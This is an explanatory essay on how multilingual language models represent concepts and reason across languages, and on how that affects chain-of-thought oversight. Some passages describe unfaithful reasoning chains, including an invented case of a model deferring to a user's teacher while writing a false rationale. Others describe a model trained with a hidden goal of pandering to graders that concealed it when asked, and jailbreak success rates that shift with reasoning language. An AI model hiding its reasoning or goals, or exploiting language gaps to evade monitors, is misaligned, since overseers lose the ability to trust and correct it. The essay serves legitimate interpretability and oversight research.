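# AI systems that reason in more than one language: how they represent concepts and how well they can be overseen

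## How a language model reads, reasons and answers in several languages

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Most current models handle dozens of languages. Many are also reasoning models, which write out their working, often at great length, before giving an answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Early reasoning models included OpenAI's o1 (2024) and R1 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The chain of thought improves answers on hard problems and gives people something to inspect when they want to find out whether a system is cheating, deceiving its users or making ordinary mistakes. However, it may be in a different language from the conversation. A model may do all its written reasoning in English and then answer a Russian user in Russian, and the person checking the system may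 read only one of the two languages.

One question can serve as the example: «Какая река длиннее: Волга или Дунай?», or "Which river is longer, the Volga or the Danube?" (The Volga, by nearly 700 kilometres.)

### From Russian text to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model works on these tokens rather than on letters or words. A common English word such as "longer" is usually a single token, while the Russian word for it, «длиннее», may well be split into two or three.

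The reason is how developers build the vocabulary. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new entry, so common sequences get their own entries. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) points out that English dominates the text that tokenizers learn from. Russian also starts at a disadvantage because the standard encoding uses two bytes for a Cyrillic letter and one for a Latin letter.

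Serval tested the explanation by training a set of small tokenizers on French and English parliamentary text, changing only the share of French. With no French in the training text, French took about 1.8 times as many tokens as the same text in English. With a quarter French, the ratio fell to 1.17. *T-pro 2.0* (Gen-T Team, 2025) describes a similar effect in a Russian reasoning model adapted from Qwen3, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3's tokenizer uses 3.12 tokens per word on Russian Wikipedia and 1.68 on English Wikipedia. The team replaced 34,000 little-used entries in the tokenizer with Cyrillic ones, which lowered the Russian figure to 2.38 without changing the English one.

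Tokens per word overstates the gap, though. Russian has no articles and leaves out "is", so the question about the rivers takes six words where English needs nine. At the Qwen3 averages that makes roughly 19 tokens against 15. A fairer measure compares whole texts with the same content, and Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, does this for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. His "premium" for a language is simply

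premium = (tokens for the text in that language) ÷ (tokens for the text in English).

For Russian it was 2.61 with OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer and 1.37 with the 2024 one. Two Chinese tokenizers fell in between, Qwen 2.5 at 1.74 and DeepSeek-V3 at 1.54. The legal text is a better guide than single sentences, though Câmara notes that legal prose is not everyday prose. In OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), which introduced the newer tokenizer, a sample greeting went from 39 tokens to 23 in Russian and from 27 to 24 in English. The Russian greeting ended up with fewer tokens than the English one, but it has ten words and the English one has seventeen.

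Extra tokens raise the price of using a reasoning model and also take up space in its context, which can hold only a limited number. A chain of thought may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the ratio of Russian to English tokens is the same for reasoning as for the Declaration, a chain of 10,000 tokens in English would need about 13,700 in Russian with the 2024 tokenizer and 17,400 with Qwen 2.5's.

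### Layers and activations

The model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. By the middle of the stack, the numbers at «длиннее» can reflect that the thing being compared is a river. These lists, one per token per layer, are called activations. The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. It produces both the chain of thought and the answer this way, one token at a time.

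A model's activations can contain reasoning steps that do not appear in its output. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They looked for features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable concept. They found one set of features for Dallas being in Texas and another for Austin being the capital of Texas, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word "Texas". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento", so the model was using the intermediate step to produce its answer.

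Such a step consists of numbers, so strictly speaking it isn't in any language. Researchers can still ask which language's words the intermediate activations most resemble, and they call that language the model's latent language.

### Where the pull towards English comes from

Models acquire most of what they can do in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Qwen3's base models saw 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Developers seldom publish the exact mix, but the web gives a rough idea of what is there to collect. English is the language of 49.5 per cent of websites, and Spanish, the runner-up, of 6 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). (Those are counts of sites. The share of English in a training set can be quite different.)

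A language's resource level is the amount of text available for training in it. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) measures this by each language's share of mC4, a public collection of web text. It classes Chinese, French and Japanese as high-resource, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian as mid-resource, and Marathi, Telugu and Swahili as low-resource. The number of speakers is a poor guide to resource level, since Marathi ranks below Afrikaans despite having many times more speakers. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) identifies Hindi, Bangla and Urdu as languages with very many speakers but poor tokenization, perhaps because their speakers often write online in English. Findings about a high-resource language such as Russian may not hold for a low-resource one such as Swahili.

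Training for reasoning comes later, usually in two steps, as Barua and colleagues describe. Developers first train the model on questions paired with worked solutions, and good solutions are scarce outside English. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

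In the simplest version of this, the reward depends only on the final answer. If the river question were a training problem, an attempt that ended in «Волга» would be rewarded whether its reasoning was in Russian, English or a mixture of both, which researchers call language mixing. If reasoning in English reaches the right answer more often, training will favour English, even though nobody decided that Russian users should get English reasoning.

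Developers can decide otherwise. The Gen-T Team trained their model on about 30,000 reasoning examples, nine tenths of them in Russian.

### Four places for a language

Language can appear in the prompt, the activations, the chain of thought and the answer. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide answering a prompt into three stages. The model works out what the prompt means, reasons in its dominant language (typically English) and then answers in the language of the prompt. If the river question were asked in Russian, the model would reason in English, with a chain of thought such as "The Volga is about 3,500 km long and the Danube about 2,900, so the Volga", and then answer «Волга».

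The stages can fail separately. In one case, a small Qwen3 model given a Swahili problem about oranges wrote in its chain of thought that the text was confusing, overlooked the one bad orange and got the answer wrong. On the easiest set of mathematics problems, this model scored 29.3 per cent in Swahili and 96.5 per cent in English. When the researchers placed a correct English translation of each problem at the start of the chain, the Swahili score rose to 88.0 per cent, so most of the gap came from difficulty reading the problems. In Spanish, the translation raised the score by less than one point. Russian was not among the ten languages tested, but its results would probably be closer to those for Spanish.

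Some models nearly always reason in one language and answer in another. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems in eight languages, including Russian. The larger models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoned in English almost regardless of what language the prompt was in and then answered in the prompt's language, so the languages of the reasoning and the answer differed in over 90 per cent of cases. Anthropic similarly tells developers, in documentation from 2025, that Claude's extended thinking works best in English but that the final output can be in any language the model supports.

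The language of a model's answer is therefore no evidence of the language of its chain of thought. *TUDUM* (2026), which describes a project to make a Qwen model reason in Turkish, explains that a model asked for a Turkish answer can reason in another language and translate only the last step. Getting it to reason in Turkish requires a separate request or separate training.

Language models sometimes reason in the language they are told to use. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 and specified the language it should reason in. For Russian questions, an automatic language detector classed the reasoning as 99.76 per cent Russian when the model was told to use Russian, and 100 per cent English when it was told to use English. But when told to reason in French about the same questions,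 the model produced 98.33 per cent English, and when told to reason in Japanese, it produced mostly Chinese. The model's compliance in Russian seems unusual, and it would be rash to generalise from it even to French, which also has plenty of text.

Experimenters can change the language of a model's reasoning chain while keeping the prompt fixed. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) tests all four combinations of English and another language for the problem and the chain. This design can show whether a model has trouble understanding Russian or reasoning in it, which a test with both the problem and the chain in Russian cannot do.

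### Legible, faithful, monitorable

A chain of thought is legible to a reader if they can understand it, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. People easily confuse the two because a fluent explanation in their own language feels honest.

Take an invented case. The user adds to the river question: «Учитель говорит, что Дунай» ("My teacher says it's the Danube"). The model answers «Дунай», and suppose that the teacher's remark is what tipped it. Here is one chain it might have written:

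> Волга длиннее, но учитель назвал Дунай. Отвечу, как учитель.

Translated into English, the model's chain of thought reads, "The Volga is longer, but the teacher named the Danube. I'll answer as the teacher did." The chain is faithful, but an overseer who reads only English can't use the original. If the model had instead written in English, "I compared the lengths of the two rivers, and the Danube is longer," the overseer could read the chain, but it would be unfaithful because no comparison settled the answer. An overseer who knew the geography would notice the mistake, but would probably assume the model didn't know which river was longer, when in fact it was deferring to the teacher.

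A translator can fix the first chain of reasoning, but there is no comparable fix for the second, which would misrepresent the model's reasoning even in a perfect translation.

The way models work does not guarantee that the chain is faithful either. In the notation of Kang and colleagues, the model generates a chain r from the prompt x, then generates the answer y from both x and r, so a remark in the prompt can influence y without passing through r. Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful chains in Claude. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its activations contained the intermediate step that its chain described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of, and when given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead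 there. Anthropic said of an earlier release that it did not know for certain whether the written thoughts represent what goes on in the model.

The practical notion is monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as how well a monitor, either a person or a second model, can predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. It depends on the monitor as well as the system, so the Russian chain above is highly monitorable for deference if the monitor reads Russian, but barely monitorable if it doesn't. It also depends on the property being monitored. For example, a chain can be wrong about how the model got its answer and still reveal that the model noticed it was being tested.

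OpenAI's researchers see reason for optimism because reinforcement learning in effect searches for chains of thought that help the model reach high-reward answers, so the chains should contain thinking that matters. This is plausible, but a chain may be useful to the model and still opaque to its overseer, and a reward for correct answers does not penalise that opacity.

### Three means of oversight

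The first method is to read the model's chain of thought. Across OpenAI's 13 evaluations, monitors with access to the chain of thought did far better in almost every setting than monitors with access to only actions and final outputs, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. This method is the most obviously vulnerable to a change of language, because it depends on reading the words.

Overseers can also read the model's activations. They may train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input and flags a property such as deception, or they may trace features by hand. Anthropic reports that researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, pandering to the biases of the automated graders that developers use in training. The model was reluctant to admit the goal when asked, but its activations contained features for it. At the time, tracing a prompt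 of some tens of words by hand took a few hours. Reading activations doesn't require a legible chain of thought, but a detector built on English examples might have learned something specific to English.

Finally, overseers can test a system's behaviour without examining its inner workings, by sending it many prompts and recording what it does. The results can depend on both the language of the prompt and the language in which the model reasons. Tam and colleagues translated 2,000 prompts that had set off OpenAI's moderation filter and counted how often models complied. They controlled the reasoning language by supplying the first word of the chain of thought, such as «Хорошо» for Russian or "Okay" for English. With Russian prompts, the attacks succeeded 16.1 per cent of the time when the models reasoned in Russian and 11.5 per cent when they reasoned in English, averaged over the models.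 A tester who recorded only the prompt language would have missed this difference. With Chinese prompts, the reasoning language made almost no difference (7.4 against 7.7 per cent).

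## Which language a model's internal activations resemble

According to a popular account, multilingual models think in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes an Estonian news report that describes a chatbot as thinking in English and translating the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. If this were literally true, it would help overseers, because a detector that reads activations and works on English prompts would find the same English inside the model when a user wrote in Russian.

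### Three hypotheses

The claim could mean quite different things. Taken literally, it means that the model translates internally. Its early layers would turn a Russian prompt into a representation of the equivalent English text, its middle layers would work on that, and its last layers would translate the result back. For the question about the Volga and the Danube, the middle-layer activations should then resemble those of a model reading "Which river is longer?", even for small words such as "is". Distinctions that English doesn't make should also disappear. Russian uses «длиннее» for longer in space and «дольше» for longer in time, and a model that had turned both into "longer" would have to recover the difference from context.

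A weaker hypothesis is that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, but that these concepts are closer to English words than to others because the training data contained so much English. On this view, the Russian and English versions of the question should produce similar activations in the middle layers. The words closest to those activations should be English in a model trained mostly on English, but not in one trained mostly on Japanese, and words from several languages might be close at once.

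Alternatively, each language may have its own space. The model would process the Russian question in a Russian region of its activations, and the closest words would be Russian throughout. The model might then be unable to use a fact it had learned from English text when asked in Russian, so its answers would vary with the language.

These can be combined. A model might keep languages apart in its outer layers and share a space in the middle, for example.

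### The logit lens

Most of the evidence comes from one technique, the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. It reuses the last step of the model's computation. The model has a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Each list is as long as an activation, and together the lists form the output matrix. To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's activation number by number with each token's list and adds up the products. The sum is that token's score, or logit. The model then turns the scores into probabilities.

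Activations have the same length at every layer, so nothing prevents a researcher from doing this early. With h_j for the activation after layer j (rescaled as the model would rescale it at the end) and u_t for the list belonging to token t, the readout is

P(t at layer j) = exp(u_t · h_j) ÷ Σ_s exp(u_s · h_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At the last layer this is the model's real prediction. At any earlier layer it is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Suppose, with invented numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens, that the scores at some layer are 6 for "flower", 4 for "花" (Chinese for flower) and 1 for "song". The exponentials are about 403, 55 and 3, so the readout is 88 per cent "flower", 12 per cent "花" and under 1 per cent "song".

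Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the model to continue. The smallest Llama-2 has 32 layers. In roughly the first half of them, the readout for prompts like this one is close to noise, with the probability spread thinly over the vocabulary. Around the middle, "flower" becomes the most probable word, although the prompt contains no English. The probability of the Chinese word then rises slowly and typically overtakes that of "flower" in the last five layers, so the model writes "花".

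### Llama-2's three phases

Llama-2 was a natural model to test for activations resembling English, because English made up 89.7 per cent of its training text, compared with 0.13 per cent for Chinese. The researchers chose words that clearly belonged to one language and had the model translate them, repeat them or use them to fill a gap in a sentence.

In the largest version, with 80 layers, translation into Chinese went through three phases. Up to layer 40, the readout spread probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens. Its entropy, which measures this spread, was about 14 bits, out of a maximum of 15. From layer 41 to layer 70, the entropy was only one or two bits and the English word dominated, before the Chinese word took over from layer 71.

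Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers hold concepts, rather than English words that are later translated, and that "flower" scores highest because the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. They based this on a second measurement, token energy, which compares how closely an activation lines up with the vocabulary's lists to how closely those lists line up with one another. Token energy stayed at about 20 per cent until layer 70 and then rose to 30, so throughout the English phase much of the activation pointed in directions that have little to do with any word in any language.

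Russian, French and German followed the same course in their experiments, but Russian is a less clean test than Chinese. All 139 Chinese words were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary, compared with only 15 of the 115 Russian words. For the rest, the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. A concept whose Russian word has no token of its own can show up in Russian only as a fragment, so the vocabulary may explain some of the English phase. Wendler and colleagues suspect something similar, because Chinese rose as early as English when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. But Estonian also overtook English early in that task, even though only one of its 99 words was a single token, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

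### Nouns in English, grammar in French

Predicting a single word after a quotation mark is an artificial test. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four newer models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the lens. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalent appeared for "du" or "le". More generally, English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but seldom for prepositions, articles and conjunctions in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23.

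The amount of English depended on the model. For Mandarin, 71 per cent of words passed through English in Gemma 2, 69 in Mixtral, 55 in Llama 3.1 and 41 in Aya-23, whose developers had trained it on 23 languages. (For languages closer to English the count is less certain, since nobody can say which language the word "water" is in when the model is writing Dutch.)

Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make their key decisions in a space centred on English. This is mostly compatible with Wendler and colleagues' account, because a concept space that leans towards English would also fit that description. Schut and colleagues' results count against literal translation, because the models' activations resemble English more for content words such as "lake" than for function words such as "the", and a translator would need both.

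*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) reports a contrary result for function words. When Gemma 3 was about to translate English sentences into Norwegian, the probability on English function words rose to 47 per cent at layer 22 and fell to 3 per cent by the end. However, the prompts contained the English sentence, and Qian and Scherrer read the activations just before the first word of the translation, where "The" would be a likely choice in English. Schut and colleagues' freely written sentences seem the better guide to ordinary text.

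### Models that saw less English

If the English in the middle layers comes from the training data, a model trained on less English should show less of it there. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, compared Llama-2 with BLOOM, whose training text was only 31.3 per cent English. They asked both models factual questions in several languages, took the ten most probable tokens at each layer and ran a language detector on them. English dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2, even for Russian questions. In BLOOM the detector found a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in Latin script. German isn't among BLOOM's official training languages, so its appearance suggests that a detector working on single tokens makes a fair number of mistakes. The BLOOM model they used was also less than a tenth the size of their Llama-2 model.

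*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes a better-controlled comparison of three models with 13 billion parameters: Llama-2, Swallow (Llama-2 with further training on text that was 90 per cent Japanese) and LLM-jp, which its developers trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the output was Japanese, Llama-2's internal activations resembled English, Swallow's resembled both languages, and LLM-jp's resembled mainly Japanese. LLM-jp's latent language also depended on the output language. Its activations gave Japanese words a higher probability than English ones when the output was Chinese, and a lower probability when the output was French.

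That is hard to reconcile with any fixed internal language, but it fits concepts that lie near several vocabularies at once. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that 38.5 per cent of the leading words in an audio model's middle layers were Chinese and 52.6 per cent were English, even though the recordings and prompts were entirely in English. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30 per cent of music clips but only 6 per cent of other clips, so the Chinese words weren't just common tokens that the lens tends to rank highly. *Getting More from Less* (2024) provides a simpler counterexample, having found no English in the intermediate layers of Qwen1.5.

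The latent language may bring cultural assumptions as well as vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues tested a small set of questions whose answers differ between countries, such as the month the school year begins. Answers read out from earlier layers tended to fit the culture of the latent language, while those from later layers moved towards the answer for the language of the question. The result deserves a larger test because it bears on whether a lean towards English affects a model's answers as well as its intermediate processing.

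### Right answers that get lost on the way out

Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why a model gets a fact right in one language and wrong in another. On their test of 2,619 facts, Llama-2 answered 81.4 per cent correctly in English, 67.0 per cent in Russian and 53.9 per cent in Chinese.

In many failures, the correct answer was present in the model's middle layers. When Llama-2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers contained "Ottawa" in English, but it answered "Toronto" in Chinese. For a Russian question about the capital of Andalusia, the correct answer ranked first in English in the middle-to-upper layers, but a wrong answer in Russian overtook it near the final layer. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports that many successful outputs had also appeared in some intermediate layer in a language other than the target language, though less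 often when the target language was well supported.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the step from concept to target language is the weak point, and they tried to fix it. They replaced the last layers with a single linear map, fitted for each language on questions the model had answered correctly. Russian accuracy rose from 67.0 to 72.7 per cent. But English accuracy also rose, from 81.4 to 85.1 per cent, even though English answers don't have to be converted from English into another language. About two thirds of the Russian gain could therefore have come from a general improvement in the last layers, which makes the fix less persuasive evidence than the individual cases.

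### Larger models and separate spaces

So far the separate-spaces hypothesis has had little support. It does better in larger models, according to Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, who tested three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 on multiple-choice questions in many languages. At each layer they used the lens to compare how probable the answer choices were in the language of the prompt and in English:

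log [ p(choices in the prompt's language) ÷ p(the same choices in English) ].

A value above zero means the activation is closer to the prompt's language. In the smaller models, the value dropped below zero in the middle layers, as one would expect from results on Llama-2. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, it was above zero from layer 22 on. Consistent with this, a plot of the activations showed the languages mostly overlapping in the middle layers of the 9-billion-parameter version but only partly in the larger one.

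Lim and colleagues argue that this has a drawback. They measured consistency by how similarly a model ranks the same answer choices in two languages, and found that larger models were more accurate but only slightly more consistent. Within a model, accuracy and consistency tended to be lower for languages whose activations differed most from those for English. Shifting smaller models' activations towards English improved their accuracy.

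The strength of the link depends on the benchmark. On a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between divergence from English and consistency was −0.4 in the smallest Qwen model, −0.2 in the middle one and zero in the largest. On a machine-translated test in ten languages, it was about −0.9 in all three. The zero correlation fits poorly with the argument, because separate spaces should do the most harm in the largest model. Lim and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can store the same knowledge several times.

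The measure may also contribute to the correlation. It averages the probability of each token in an answer, given the earlier tokens, and the second half of a split word is easy to predict from the first. Languages that the tokenizer cuts into many pieces would then look closer to their own space than they are, and models often do badly in those languages anyway. This can't explain the difference between model sizes within a family, which share a tokenizer, so the main finding still holds. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) is broadly consistent with that finding. Earlier work had mostly found such features in the first and last layers, but the paper's subtitle, "Everywhere", suggests that they appear throughout the model.

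### What nearness to English words can prove

All of these studies infer the language from the tokens the lens returns, and the lens can only return tokens in the model's vocabulary. The probabilities of those tokens must add up to one, so if an activation held a concept of "river" with no language attached, the lens would still produce the nearest word.

It can also miss a great deal. Split an activation h into two parts, c and r, where r is at right angles to every token's list. Then u_t · r is zero for every token, and so

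u_t · h = u_t · c + u_t · r = u_t · c.

The readout is the same whatever r contains. It could hold the fact that the user wrote in Russian, or the difference between «длиннее» and «дольше», and the lens would show "longer" either way. In Llama-2 the lists span the whole space, so no part of an activation is completely invisible, but the low token energy in the middle layers suggests that much of it is nearly so. Early layers have a further problem, because they were not trained to work with the output matrix. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers for this reason.

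Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations to test which language they resemble, using up to 12 models and 27 languages, including Russian. The plain logit lens gave the most English. The tuned lens, which first applies a correction trained separately for each layer to predict the final activation, gave mostly the languages of the task. The third method doesn't use the vocabulary. It fits a statistical cluster to each language's activations, then identifies which cluster a new activation falls in, and it also gave mostly the languages of the task. The disagreement was especially wide in Llama 3.1, where, between halfway and three quarters of the way through the layers, the logit lens still showed a good deal of English while the clusters already pointed mostly to the language of the prompt.

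Both alternatives can bias the result. Wendler and colleagues considered the tuned lens but rejected it, arguing that a correction trained to predict a Chinese output would turn an English intermediate stage into Chinese and hide what they were looking for. Clusters fitted to Russian text may pick up the Cyrillic script or the way the tokenizer splits it, rather than the language the model is working in. Bayazit and colleagues say they have no ground truth and can't tell which method is right.

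Comparisons between models are more reliable than claims about a single model. Using the same lens and the same translation tasks between non-English languages, Bayazit and colleagues found that English was a strong competitor in Llama-2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, a recent model with broad language coverage. A biased lens could make English look stronger in all three models, but it would not easily produce that order. The order also matches the findings of Schut and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues. Further training to follow instructions made little difference, even though it often uses less multilingual data.

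The newest results raise the further possibility that some of the English has nothing to do with meaning. Qian and Scherrer measured how much probability Gemma 3 placed on Cyrillic tokens when it was about to translate an English sentence into Russian. The share was only 5 to 10 per cent up to layer 23, jumped to 38 per cent at layer 24 and reached 97 per cent at the last layer, 33. By copying activations between runs, they located a switch towards English output at layer 16 and the content of the sentence at layer 17. Activations averaged over many other sentences worked just as well for the switch, so it carried no information about the particular sentence. The switch also came before the content in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, though less sharply in Llama 3.1.

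A model that translated internally would need some content to translate before it could produce English. A default towards English that appears before the content looks more like a setting for the output language, which later layers override when the prompt calls for Russian. However, Qian and Scherrer examined only the last token of the prompt, and the content may well have been present earlier at other positions. Even so, literal translation now looks like the least likely of the three hypotheses. A shared space that leans towards English accounts for most of the results on smaller models, and languages become more separate as models grow.

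All these experiments need access to a model's weights, so they cover only open models, and few involve written reasoning. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) is one exception. It applied the lens at the first token of the chain of thought in Qwen3 and two models for Japanese, CAT-Thinking and a newer Swallow model. Qwen3 shifted to English earliest. The other two were similar through most of their layers and differed only in the last few, where Swallow shifted to English and CAT-Thinking to Japanese or Chinese (the lens can't separate these languages because they share so many characters). An overseer comparing the chains of thought of Swallow and CAT-Thinking would see two thinking languages and could easily overestimate how much the models differ internally.

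## Which concepts and computations languages share inside a model

The logit lens shows which words an activation lies close to, but not what the model does with it. Suppose a model is given the question «Какая река длиннее: Волга или Дунай?» ("Which river is longer, the Volga or the Danube?") and an activation in its middle layers lies close to the English word "longer". The model might use this activation to compare the rivers, or the activation might have no effect on the answer. To find out, researchers need to break activations into smaller parts and change them selectively. If the part that handles "longer" also handles the Russian «длиннее», altering it should change the model's answers in both languages.

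### Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Neurons, the individual numbers that a model computes, are poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

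The version that matters most here is the cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each token. The transcoder learns to imitate the MLPs. Each of its features reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. In symbols,

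a_ℓ = f(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ.

Here x_ℓ is the model's activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how strongly each of that layer's features is active, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP's output. The function f sets weak values to zero, and E and D are matrices learned in training. Training reduces the difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output, with a penalty for using many features at once. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which typically only about a hundred are active at any one token. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

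An attribution graph then shows how the active features lead from the prompt to the next token. The number on each arrow is the strength of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection. In the Dallas example from earlier, suppose (with invented numbers) that the "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 1.5. The "Texas" feature then contributes 3. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 4, the total input to "say Austin" is 7. The contributions can be added like this only because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why the model used one earlier token rather than another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the unimportant ones typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

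When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. They can make the two models match exactly on any particular prompt by adding corrections, but nobody can interpret the corrections. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a subtler problem. In a toy model whose workings were known in advance, transcoders rewrote multi-step computations as sums of one-step computations, and the penalty on active features encouraged this. An attribution graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, to be tested by changing features in the original model.

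### The opposite of "small"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the technical study behind the Dallas example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The sentence stopped at an opening quotation mark, where the next word had to be the opposite of "small": "big" or "large" in English, "grand" in French or "大" in Chinese.

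The three attribution graphs have the same overall structure. Features for small size activate at the word for "small", and features for antonyms activate at the end of the prompt. Together they activate features for large size, which respond to text in many languages. Other features track the language of the prompt. Some of these respond specifically to an opening quotation mark in French or in Chinese, and they activate output features such as one for "big" in Chinese.

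The computation therefore has an operation (finding the antonym), a word to apply it to and an output language. Lindsey and colleagues changed each of these separately:

- They suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt, and the model produced an antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
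- They replaced the features that track the prompt's language with those for another language. The model gave the right antonym in the new language.

These swaps are much better evidence than a similarity score, because features from an English prompt worked in the middle of a French or Chinese computation. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in the English prompt before the answer changed, and the researchers set them to six times their English level. The threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages, as one would expect if the model used the same mechanism for all three.

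The circuits are similar but not identical. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the researchers removed the unimportant parts. A feature can therefore be active in two languages but matter much more in one. Attribution graphs also leave out changes in attention, so they missed a central step in which the antonym features appear to lead to "large" by changing where the model attends.

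Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. They also warn that finding no problem in a model with this method would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

### English as the default output

The swaps can't show whether the shared features are neutral between languages or are English features that the model uses for every language. Lindsey and colleagues believe the features are genuinely multilingual, but found that English is favored at the output. The multilingual features for large size often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more on an extra set of features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

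The model also handles an opening quotation mark differently in English. In French and Chinese, the features for the mark promote the answer in that language, but the English ones have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English answer. Instead, they suppress other features that would have pushed the answer away from English, including one that makes "large" more likely in Romance languages and less likely in English. The model seems to answer in English by default, with an English prompt suppressing the features that would override that default. This would fit the early switch towards English output that Qian and Scherrer found in open models.

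### How much two languages overlap

One short sentence about opposites could be an unusually easy case. To get a broader estimate, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (features active in both texts) ÷ (features active in either text).

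Suppose, with invented numbers, that an English paragraph about the Volga activates 80 features and its Russian translation activates 70, with 50 in common. Together they activate 80 + 70 − 50 = 100 different features, so the IoU is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. A Russian paragraph about cooking might also activate 70 features and share 20 with the English one, since some features respond to almost any text. That would give an IoU of 20 ÷ 130, or about 0.15. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs is necessary because only the part of the translation's IoU above 0.15 could come from shared meaning.

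In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher than in a smaller model, especially for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model.

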